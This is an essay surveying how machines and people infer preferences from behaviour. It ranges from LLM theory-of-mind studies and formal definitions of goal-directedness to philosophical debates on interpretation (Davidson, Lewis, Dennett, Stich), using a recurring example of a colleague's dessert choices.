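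More recent work has looked mainly at what models choose themselves. This matters if a model judges others partly by simulating them, because its own way of choosing could affect its verdicts much as Ben's love of cake affects his. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models standing in for people in business experiments showed the human biases but came closer to the best decisions on average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering follow the rules of rational choice more consistently than models which don't. Some of their departures from human behaviour were odd, such as valuing things less once they owned them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. Correcting every machine judge for overestimating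 human rationality would therefore be too simple.

Another approach is to give the machine a procedure to follow. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) asked models to infer an agent's preferences from the path it took. When the models answered directly or reasoned step by step, their answers didn't correlate significantly with the best possible inference. When they had to consider several possible preferences, work out how an agent with each would move, and weigh the possibilities using Bayes' rule, the correlation reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. But the procedure includes the researchers' own assumption about how preferences lead to movements.

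Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found a more basic error in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The researchers told the models about two currencies of equal value and reported that people preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anybody who just wanted more money would choose the same way, so these choices are no evidence that people like Tenits better. Yet when the models chose between a lottery and a fixed sum, they favoured sums in the currency that people had supposedly preferred. The instructions also mentioned that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which a human reader might have taken as a hint. The study measured the models' own choices, so it shows only indirectly what they had concluded about people.

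Another of their experiments bears on whether psychology papers can teach a machine what a bias is. The models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then decided whether to accept various bets. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed, even though the research described it as a bias. However, the instructions told the models to use only the information provided, which encouraged them to copy the bias. A model that imitates a mistake could also still correctly identify it as a mistake if asked.

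In the newest of these tests, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the machine is the subject. The researchers told models what to prefer, then inferred the models' preferences from their choices. The inferred preferences differed from the instructed ones. When the researchers kept the instructed preferences and attributed the whole difference to imperfect decision-making, they predicted further choices less well than when they let both preferences and errors vary. They accept that the difference may come from how the models turned instructions into choices, from tasks that didn't separate the preferences well, or from a poor assumption about how the models decide. This is Ben's problem with Ana, except that the researchers had told the subject what to want and still couldn't be sure what its choices revealed about its preferences.

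De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a different reason for optimism, that a machine can infer some values from others. He has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from more basic wants, such as staying healthy. In general, the value V of an outcome o is whatever it is worth for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

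V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over every outcome x that o affects

Suppose someone regards catching flu as a loss of 100 and believes a vaccination would cut the risk from 15% to 5%. Their expected loss would fall from 15 to 5, so the vaccination is worth 10 to them even if they don't value it for its own sake. A machine could calculate this without observing whether they get vaccinated.

If human values are connected in this way, a few labels could be enough to infer many other values. Ben could take Ana's gym membership and early nights as evidence that she cares about her health, and infer that she values fruit as a means to it. But he can't use the formula to work out how much she values cake for its own sake, so he can't work out which dessert she values more overall. The method also assumes that people value whatever they believe will serve their other aims, which de Font-Reaulx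 calls instrumental rationality. That assumption is safe enough in the case of scorpions, but less safe for someone who may have the right beliefs about fruit and still not want it at one o'clock.

Overall, the evidence favours the optimistic scenario for familiar situations. Machines have learned to interpret simple choices much as people do, without first being given a theory of preferences. The evidence does much less to rule out the pessimistic scenario, in which machines can also succeed near the labelled examples but fail further away. Testing for that failure would require unfamiliar cases with known right answers. For preferences, the answers normally come from human judges or the subjects themselves, who are least reliable in unfamiliar cases. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for instance, tests machine-written summaries of people's preferences about films and moral dilemmas partly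 by asking those people which summary they prefer.

Full success would not remove the circularity either. A machine that interpreted people perfectly by this standard would reach the same verdict about Ana as a careful human judge. It might lack Ben's love of cake, which would be an improvement. But it would have learned from people what counts as a lapse, so its agreement with Ben would be no more independent than Carl's.

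### Defining goals without a human judge

A machine that learns from people can also learn to attribute preferences to things that have none. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* notes that humans attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market. Weakening the empathy module would reduce these errors but cause more errors about actual people. Armstrong thinks this shows that the module is a product of human evolution, not of pure logic, so aliens and humans would probably misjudge each other however much information they had. Several researchers have tried to define goals mathematically for any physical system, without using the module.

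Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with a world made only of cells that change according to fixed rules. Nothing in this world is marked as an agent. To find out whether a pattern of cells, s, has a goal, u, he applies Bayes' rule:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here P(s | u) is the probability that someone who wanted u and chose approximately rationally would have picked the pattern s. P(u) is how plausible the goal u is in itself, and simpler goals count as more plausible.

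The formula explains why a thermostat doesn't seem to want disorder, even though it increases disorder, as almost everything does. Suppose a million patterns would increase disorder about equally well, but only a thousand would keep a room at 20 degrees. A chooser picking at random among the patterns that suit its goal is then a thousand times as likely to pick the thermostat's actual pattern if the goal is the temperature. But if the temperature goal takes ten more bits to describe, the usual simplicity rule, which halves a goal's plausibility for each extra bit, makes it 1,024 times less plausible and almost exactly cancels that advantage. A different language for describing goals could make either goal the more plausible one.

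Oesterheld acknowledges that the starting probabilities are "ultimately subjective", and that there are no "true intentions" behind the pattern for the formula to find. The definition also assumes a planner, the approximately rational chooser, which the theorem shows can't be inferred from behaviour. The definition could also give strange results for Ana. Somebody who wanted her to eat fruit would hardly have given her a craving for cake, whereas somebody who wanted her to have many descendants might well have given her both the craving and the prudence to resist it sometimes. Yet few people would conclude that she wants many descendants.

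Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, first ask whether a system has goals at all, by comparing two explanations of its behaviour, that it is a device and that it is an agent. A device follows rules such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", while an agent usually takes the best step towards some goal and occasionally makes a mistake. Both explanations start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities from the observed behaviour. In their test, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one of them, the agent explanation came out more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable.

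The verdicts depend on which goals the program can consider, and in this test there were only four, one for each balloon. The program classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device. Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list. The verdicts also depend on whether goals can change. One triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turn towards another. The agent explanation was overwhelmingly more probable than the device explanation if it allowed such switches, and overwhelmingly less probable if it required a single fixed goal. Whether goals can change would also matter in judging Ana, who orders fruit in advance and takes cake at the counter. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the result includes the observer's biases and background knowledge, even when the observer is a machine.

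Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every such measure shows how well a system fits a particular mathematical description, and cannot reveal a goal that the system has independently of that description. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three. They accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers are open about these assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses one of these assumptions by judging an AI agent's actions against what the agent appears to believe about its surroundings. This avoids mistaking a false belief for a lack of purpose, but researchers must first identify the agent's beliefs.

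The most ambitious attempt comes from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she wrote with Appel, presents a theory that determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. Kosoy wants to use it to identify which of those computations are agents and work out what each agent is trying to achieve. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes an AI system that would use this method to learn its user's values and act on them. The system would not depend on the user reporting those values, so it could not gain anything by tampering with the reports.

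The proposal assumes that agency has a simple mathematical theory, as probability does, and that humans fit it closely enough for the definition to identify their values correctly. Kosoy acknowledges a serious difficulty with the second assumption. In the current theory, roughly speaking, an agent can never want a computation not to happen, but people do seem to want this, for example when they wish a painful experience had never occurred. Kosoy regards this conflict as the strongest objection to the theory, which makes sense only if what people ordinarily say about their preferences is evidence of what they prefer. So Kosoy still relies on human judgement to tell whether the definition is correct, even though the definition doesn't mention a human judge.

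## Whether an inferred preference is discovered or projected

Kosoy checks a mathematical definition of preference against what people ordinarily say they prefer. This makes sense if ordinary judgements are evidence of a separate fact about people. But if having a preference just consists in being judged to have it, even the best definition can only restate those judgements more neatly. Philosophers have debated which view is right for decades, usually with beliefs as their example, and "Ana prefers fruit" means something different on each view.

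### The case for a fact about Ana

Realists hold that Ana is in some state of liking or wanting, and that judges can be right or wrong about it, as they can about her blood pressure. A reader called Veedrac, who defended this view in a discussion with Armstrong, prefers a happy life to one of pure agony and thinks anyone who denies this is factually wrong. The impossibility theorem shows that a formula for someone's behaviour and its sign-flipped version are about equally simple. But Veedrac saw no way to extend this result from formulas to people, who are physical creatures rather than programs drawn at random.

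Veedrac's main argument compares preferences with temperature. Writing a temperature down requires mapping it onto numbers, and the mapping is arbitrary. Bigger numbers can stand for hotter or colder things, and neither rule is simpler. Anders Celsius's own scale, for example, put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100. Some rooms really are hotter than others, even though someone who didn't know which way a scale ran couldn't reliably heat a room by making the number bigger. A reward function is likewise a way of writing preferences down, so if many reward functions fit Ana, they may only be different notations for the same preferences.

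This is a good reply to the sign flip. In the flipped account, Ana gives cake a reward of −1 and chooses whatever has the lowest reward. If the numbers mean nothing beyond their role in producing her choices, this is the ordinary account with the signs reversed, and −1 doesn't mean dislike. The flipped account differs from the ordinary one only if the sign has a fixed meaning, for example if positive numbers correspond to pleasure. But then Ana's evident pleasure in cake is evidence against it.

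The reply is less useful for Ben's two verdicts. You would wear the same coat whether the forecast was 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but you would serve Ana a different dessert depending on whether the verdict was "she prefers cake by 1.39" or "she prefers fruit by 0.61, and temptation adds 2 to cake". Both verdicts imply the same overall push towards cake, but they divide it differently between preference and temptation. Two people could disagree in the same way about a sunny terrace if they agreed on how warm it felt but not on whether the sunshine should count. Meteorologists avoid that dispute by measuring air temperature in the shade, but there is no agreed way to measure Ana's preference without the effect of temptation.

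Veedrac's own example is also an easy one, because people choose happiness over agony, enjoy it more and approve of it on reflection. Veedrac uses "preference" to mean roughly liking one thing more than another. If Ana enjoys cake more, she may prefer it in that sense. Ben would then have his answer, but only because the definition already puts enjoyment ahead of considered judgement.

Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe humans as having any specific preferences. He said the empathy module makes it natural for people to see one another as flawed seekers of good things, much as they find "Thor is angry" a more natural explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, even though the Thor explanation is far more complicated. Veedrac answered that Thor becomes the only reasonable explanation once you see him in the sky hurling lightning, and asked whether an observer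 who fully understood conscious experience would still find no preferences in humans.

If liking is a feeling, such an observer would find it, and Armstrong's claim would be false of at least some preferences. Ana would still be a hard case. The observer might find that she enjoys the cake, regrets it afterwards and means to eat fruit tomorrow, but none of these facts identifies her real preference.

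### Interpretation and charity

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning a language from scratch. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs by. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would suit the same occasions. Quine argued that with enough adjustments to how other words are translated, two different dictionaries could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that nothing would make one of them the right one.

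Ben's problem looks similar, since different pairs of planner and reward function fit the same policy. But Quine's conclusion also needs his view, which Byrne explains in *Interpretivism*, that only dispositions to behave could settle what words mean. Someone who thinks feelings or brain states can settle what Ana wants will reject the corresponding premise about preferences.

Donald Davidson accepted that interpretation is partly indeterminate, and asked how anyone manages it at all. To know what a speaker means by a sentence, we need to know what the speaker believes, but most of our evidence about those beliefs comes from the speaker's sentences. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) he argues that an interpreter has to work out both together. The interpreter also has to apply a principle of charity, which means finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of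 the good" by the interpreter's own standards. This rules out the more absurd accounts of Ana, such as the one in which she hates food and cares only about the colour of her tray.

Charity can still mislead Ben. Suppose the canteen's fruit is ripe, but the only pear Ana ever tried there was hard. If Ben credits her with as many true beliefs as possible, he will assume she knows the fruit is good and conclude from her choices that she prefers cake. Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, it tells interpreters to attribute the attitudes they suppose they would have in the other person's circumstances. Ben would distrust the fruit too after that pear, so he can explain Ana's choices by an understandable mistake and leave open the possibility that she prefers fruit.

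Both rules start from the judge. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to derive what Karl believes, desires and means. Under the principle of charity, we should interpret Karl as desiring what he ought to desire, which in practice means what we think he ought to desire. To the complaint that this is only our opinion, Lewis answers: "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

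His own version does not simply hand our desires to Karl. It requires some set of basic values that could explain both sides, at least approximately:

basic values + our beliefs → our desires

the same basic values + Karl's beliefs → Karl's desires

Lewis allows that upbringing can change tastes too, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel. On this version, Ben can assume that Ana cares about pleasure and health, as he does, but not that she shares his love of cake. He can't infer from this how she weighs pleasure against health at one o'clock.

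Lewis adds that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his actions reasonable. Lewis lets desires vary with time, so an interpretation could give Ana a stronger desire for cake at the counter and for fruit when she orders ahead. An interpretation that gives her steadier desires has to describe some of her choices as lapses. Lewis accepts that there may be no interpretation that satisfies all the principles perfectly, and that different compromises can then be equally good. One of his examples is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief", and Ana may be a milder case.

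He refuses to accept that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He writes that anyone who proved this would only have shown that "we have not yet found all the constraints". The impossibility theorem does not refute him, because it allows planners that violate every principle on his list. But he calls his confidence a credo, and Ben can't use a constraint that nobody has found.

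### Whether more facts about people would help

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. In a mass-produced calculator, a certain electrical state might store a number in register 17. If one calculator has a manufacturing defect, that state may not do its usual job. We would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of this model. Similarly, Karl may desire fame even if nothing in his behaviour suggests it, if he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people.

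On this view, Ana wants fruit if she is in the state that usually leads people to seek it, even if she never chooses it. A neuroscientist might one day be able to find out whether she is in that state. But Ben would have to decide whom to compare her with, because the same state might usually lead people in general to seek fruit and dieters to feel guilty.

Lewis says that a person's attitudes are indeterminate where the best interpretations of them conflict. We may then attribute to the person only the attitudes that all these interpretations share, in which case Ana has no preference between the desserts. A bolder rule is to attribute every attitude that any of the interpretations includes, in which case she prefers each dessert to the other.

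Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would narrow the range of possible interpretations. It studies how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices, and its theorems let us work backwards from consistent choices. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that none of the existing theorems can do what Lewis and Davidson wanted. Richard Jeffrey's version, which they relied on, fixes only the product of how likely something seems to a person and how much they value it. If Ana's choices put this product at 0.3 for getting a good pear, she may think it 60% likely and value it at 0.5, or think it 40% likely and value it at 0.75.

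Leonard Savage's theory does separate the two numbers, but it requires people to have preferences about impossible actions, such as one with the same outcome whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. Other versions separate them by adding facts about what people believe, which an interpreter can't determine from their behaviour. These gaps are failures of the method if, as the paper assumes, there is a fact about what a person believes and desires. An interpretivist could instead say that there is no such fact where the method gives no answer.

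### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett tests attributions of belief and desire by how well they predict behavior. One can try to predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to treat it as a player who wants to win, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Dennett says, in a passage Byrne quotes, that to really believe something is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He treats desires similarly, and as a rough guide attributes to people the desires they ought to have, given their biological needs. His list of these desires, reproduced in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), includes both food and health, so it supports attributing a desire for either dessert.

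Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to a system when they predict its behavior, whatever mechanism produces it. He imagines a woman, Mary, and two robots that act as she does. One robot copies her mental processes, and the other gets the same results with a quite different program. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the ordinary actions of both robots, so Dennett attributes them to all three. A realist who identifies preferring with a feeling would first want to know whether the robots feel anything.

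In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that preferences on this view are more than useful fictions. He uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots as an example. If a picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot. Dennett calls a pattern real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody has found it. Observers with different senses or interests may notice different patterns, but their agreement doesn't make a pattern real. They can test a pattern by betting on it, and Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them.

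By this standard, Ana's behaviour contains a real pattern, because someone who knows that she orders fruit ahead and takes cake at the counter can bet successfully on her lunches. But Dennett doesn't think a real pattern always settles what someone wants. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her behaviour well and attributes his errors to noise. They may disagree even about whether she will kill herself, yet do equally well in the long run. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

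Davidson had compared such differences to those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this makes them sound too harmless, since Brown and Jones would place different bets. Ben and Dina, however, expect the same lunches, so an example in one of Dennett's footnotes fits them better. Two people make exactly the same predictions about a machine but describe it as running different programs. On both descriptions the machine sometimes makes errors, but the two people disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says that the question of which program the machine is really running has no answer.

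He also describes several attitudes to noise. One person may copy every stray dot, another may record only how many there are, and a copy editor removes misprints to restore the intended text. Ben is like the copy editor when he treats Ana's cake as a misprint for fruit. An editor usually knows what the author meant to write, or can ask. Ana has told Ben that she wants to eat fruit, but he and Dina disagree about whether that remark gives the intended text.

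### Similarity to the speaker

Stephen Stich gives the observer a larger role. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), he calls everyday talk of beliefs and desires "projective, context sensitive, observer relative". He argues in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) that when I say you believe something, I am saying that you are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to say the same thing sincerely. How similar the states must be depends on who is speaking and why.

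Stich describes an old woman, Mrs T, who had lost most of her memory. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead. She used the same words as a historian who believes this, but drew almost none of the same conclusions. One might say that she believes it when discussing which sentences she remembers, but would not when discussing what she understands.

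The argument applies to some judgments about desires more than others. Similarity hardly matters when Ben says which things Ana wants, because they both know what cake and fruit are. Ana can also want one more than the other without resembling him, so that comparison need not depend on him. But Ben relies on similarity to decide whether her pull towards cake is a want or a craving. If it resembles what he feels when he breaks his own diet, he calls it a craving. Dina likewise doesn't count Ana's regret as a preference for fruit, because she notices that it resembles the guilt Dina was brought up to feel.

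On Stich's account, Ben and Dina might not be contradicting each other, just as two people in different towns don't contradict each other when they call different stations "nearby". Each can still be wrong by their own standard. For example, Ben has misdescribed Ana if her pull towards cake is nothing like his cravings.

Stich accepts that everyday talk about desires is useful, but he thinks science should avoid it, partly because it describes people well only to the extent that they resemble the speaker. In his view, a psychology built on such talk would miss regularities in young children, animals and people from very different cultures. He does not conclude that nobody has desires, and Marras, reviewing the book, distinguishes his thesis from the harsher view that everyday psychological terms refer to nothing.

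Armstrong also makes preferences depend on the observer, but for a practical reason. In his view, Dennett's stance is for predicting what somebody will do, while attributing preferences is for finding out what would satisfy them. Success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second, because an artificial intelligence could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. Armstrong says it "would not be wrong", but it would be useless for deciding what to do for them. He isn't troubled that preferences are subjective in this sense, because humans can use empathy and self-reflection to define them well enough for their own purposes.

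### Whether every verdict is equally good

None of these views implies that Ben can say whatever he likes about Ana. Byrne compares interpretivism with the idea that an act is good if an idealised, impartial human observer would judge it good. An observer from another society who disagreed would be mistaken, because the definition refers to a particular standard and not to whoever is judging. The standard can also be tied to people as they actually are, so that the moral facts would have been the same even if everyone's judgements had been different. Preference could be defined in the same way, and Ben would then be wrong whenever the ideal judge disagreed with him.

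Bad interpretations also tend to require more and more added assumptions. Dennett describes someone who insists that a woman did not believe her gun was loaded, and who defends this by saying that she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, then that she did so because of some fantasy, and so on. A judge who maintained that Ana hates cake would soon have to explain away her smile, her second helping and her complaint when the cake ran out.

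Byrne himself rejects interpretivism, partly because some thoughts leave no trace. You might glimpse a rabbit on a walk, think "a rabbit", and forget it. You did notice the rabbit, but an onlooker could not tell. Likewise, Ana could pass a fruit stall, want a pear for a second, and then forget it. The ideal judge would miss this unless they knew what she would have said if asked. Armstrong and Mindermann's judge does know that. But Byrne objects that no real interpreter has this kind of knowledge, so such a judge no longer resembles the human practice that was supposed to define the right answer.

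McGinn (1986) argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson were right about charity, it would have the absurd consequence that doubts about other minds could not arise. Ben can, for example, wonder whether the most charitable account of Ana is wrong.

These objections make a strong case that some wants exist whether or not anyone could detect them. They don't show that one of Ana's conflicting wants must be her overall preference. A realist can accept that a momentary want for a pear was real and still agree with Lewis that there may be no definite answer about what Ana prefers for lunch.

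### Files on a disk

The reader who compared values to computer files had a good reason to think that useful high-level descriptions can be objective. Even if a physicist could do without the idea of a file, whether a disk contains last year's accounts isn't a matter of taste, because people who have never met can open the file and read the same numbers.

This works even though the meaning of the data depends on a convention. The byte 11111111 stands for 255 under one common convention and for −1 under another. An engineer can tell which convention a program uses from what it does with the byte, for example whether it treats it as more or less than 5. Relabeling every number and every operation to reverse the signs would only produce a new notation for the same machine. The comparison therefore supports Veedrac's reply to the sign flip.

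A computer keeps its own index of files and uses it to find them, so engineers don't impose the divisions between files from outside. For Ben to discover a distinction between Ana's wants and her lapses, her brain would similarly need to keep the two separate and use the distinction to control what she does. Avoiding the cake display would be a sign of this, but it would show only which impulses she tries to control. Dina could still attribute that control to guilt.

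Even files have borderline cases. On many computers, deleting a file removes its entry from the index but leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites them. The owner says the file is gone, while a police investigator says it is still there and recovers it. Both know all the facts, but they disagree because "file" has no precise meaning that covers this case. Similarly, "preference" may apply objectively to most of what Ana wants but leave the case of her dessert unsettled.

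### Improving a measure without a standard

Even if people have to start from human judgements of preference, they may be able to improve on them. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes how scientists overcame a similar circularity. They needed to know the true temperatures to find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, but they needed a working thermometer to know those temperatures.

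People first judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold. Early instruments rose and fell roughly as things felt warmer or cooler, which was the first reason to trust them. Later, people used the instruments to correct their sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and it is easier to believe that your hands have adapted than that the water has two temperatures.

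Scientists needed fixed points to compare thermometers, but even the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and how it was heated. The temperature of the steam above it was steadier. Thermometers that agreed at freezing and boiling could still disagree in between. For example, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 degrees when a mercury one read 50.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without deciding in advance which was right, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. The mercury thermometers therefore could not all be correct, although the air thermometers might still have been wrong. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later defined temperature through the theory of heat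 and work, and good gas thermometers needed only small corrections to match his definition. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the old one.

Ben can copy Regnault's test by checking whether Ana's advance orders agree when she orders for Tuesday or Friday, on paper or by phone, through him or through Carl. If her orders depend on who is asking, he should trust them less. Such tests can separate better measures from worse ones, as the earlier comparison of people's survey answers and game choices two weeks apart did.

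He can also look for corrections. Perhaps the sight of food raises its appeal by a similar amount for most people and most foods. He could then convert between her choices at the counter and her advance orders, but he still wouldn't know which to trust. Similarly, a conversion table between alcohol and mercury thermometers doesn't show which liquid expands evenly. Physicists got further because laws connect temperature to pressure, melting, engines and much else, and a poor scale makes all of those laws more complicated.

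Preferences have some connections of this kind. What people want helps explain what they choose, what they pay for, what they go out of their way to get and whether they are glad afterwards. When all of these indicate the same preference, as they do for happiness over agony, it is hard to believe that the judge is only projecting it. For Ana they conflict, and no theory yet explains the conflict as well as the theory of heat explained the behaviour of thermometers.

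Such a theory might not give Ben a single answer. In the eighteenth century, scientists learned to distinguish heat from temperature. A bath of warm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling water, though its temperature is lower, so "which has more warmth?" turned out to be two questions. "Which does Ana prefer?" may also be two questions, one about what attracts her most and one about what she would stand by on reflection. If so, Ben could know both answers, and more measurement would not help him decide which one to act on when he orders her lunch.

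### What each view makes of circularity

The views disagree about whether it matters that a human judge uses human judgement.

| View | The judge's own tastes affect the verdict | Judge and subject share assumptions | There is no fact beyond what people attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | An error | An error wherever the assumptions are false | An error, since the fact is there anyway |
| Interpretivism | An error if a better interpretation would leave them out | Unavoidable, and mostly harmless | Harmless, if the best interpretation is what makes the verdict true |
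| Stich's observer-relativity | Unavoidable when deciding what counts as similar | Harmless in daily life, but an error in science | Unavoidable for everyday talk about wants |
| Armstrong's stance | An error if other people and the subject would reject the verdict | Harmless for ordinary human purposes | Unavoidable |

Interpretivists differ. Lewis mentions an interpreter only to dramatise the problem, because he thinks the physical facts about people fix what they desire, insofar as anything does. Byrne therefore doesn't count him as an interpretivist. But Lewis also thinks that common-sense principles about people define what "desire" means. Someone who rejected all of them would no longer be talking about desire, so sharing them is harmless. Dennett also requires a shared way of interpreting people to be useful for predicting what they do.

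Suppose that in fifty years everybody, including Ana, believes that cravings reveal the true self and plans are only social pressure. They look back at this year's lunches and agree that she preferred cake. If she preferred fruit this year, a realist will say they are all mistaken. An interpretivist who ties the standard to people as they are now will agree, provided today's best interpretation is that she preferred fruit. For Stich, people then and now could both be speaking truly, because each group compares her with itself. Armstrong would say the two groups take different stances towards her, and he would still have to choose a stance before choosing a dessert for her.
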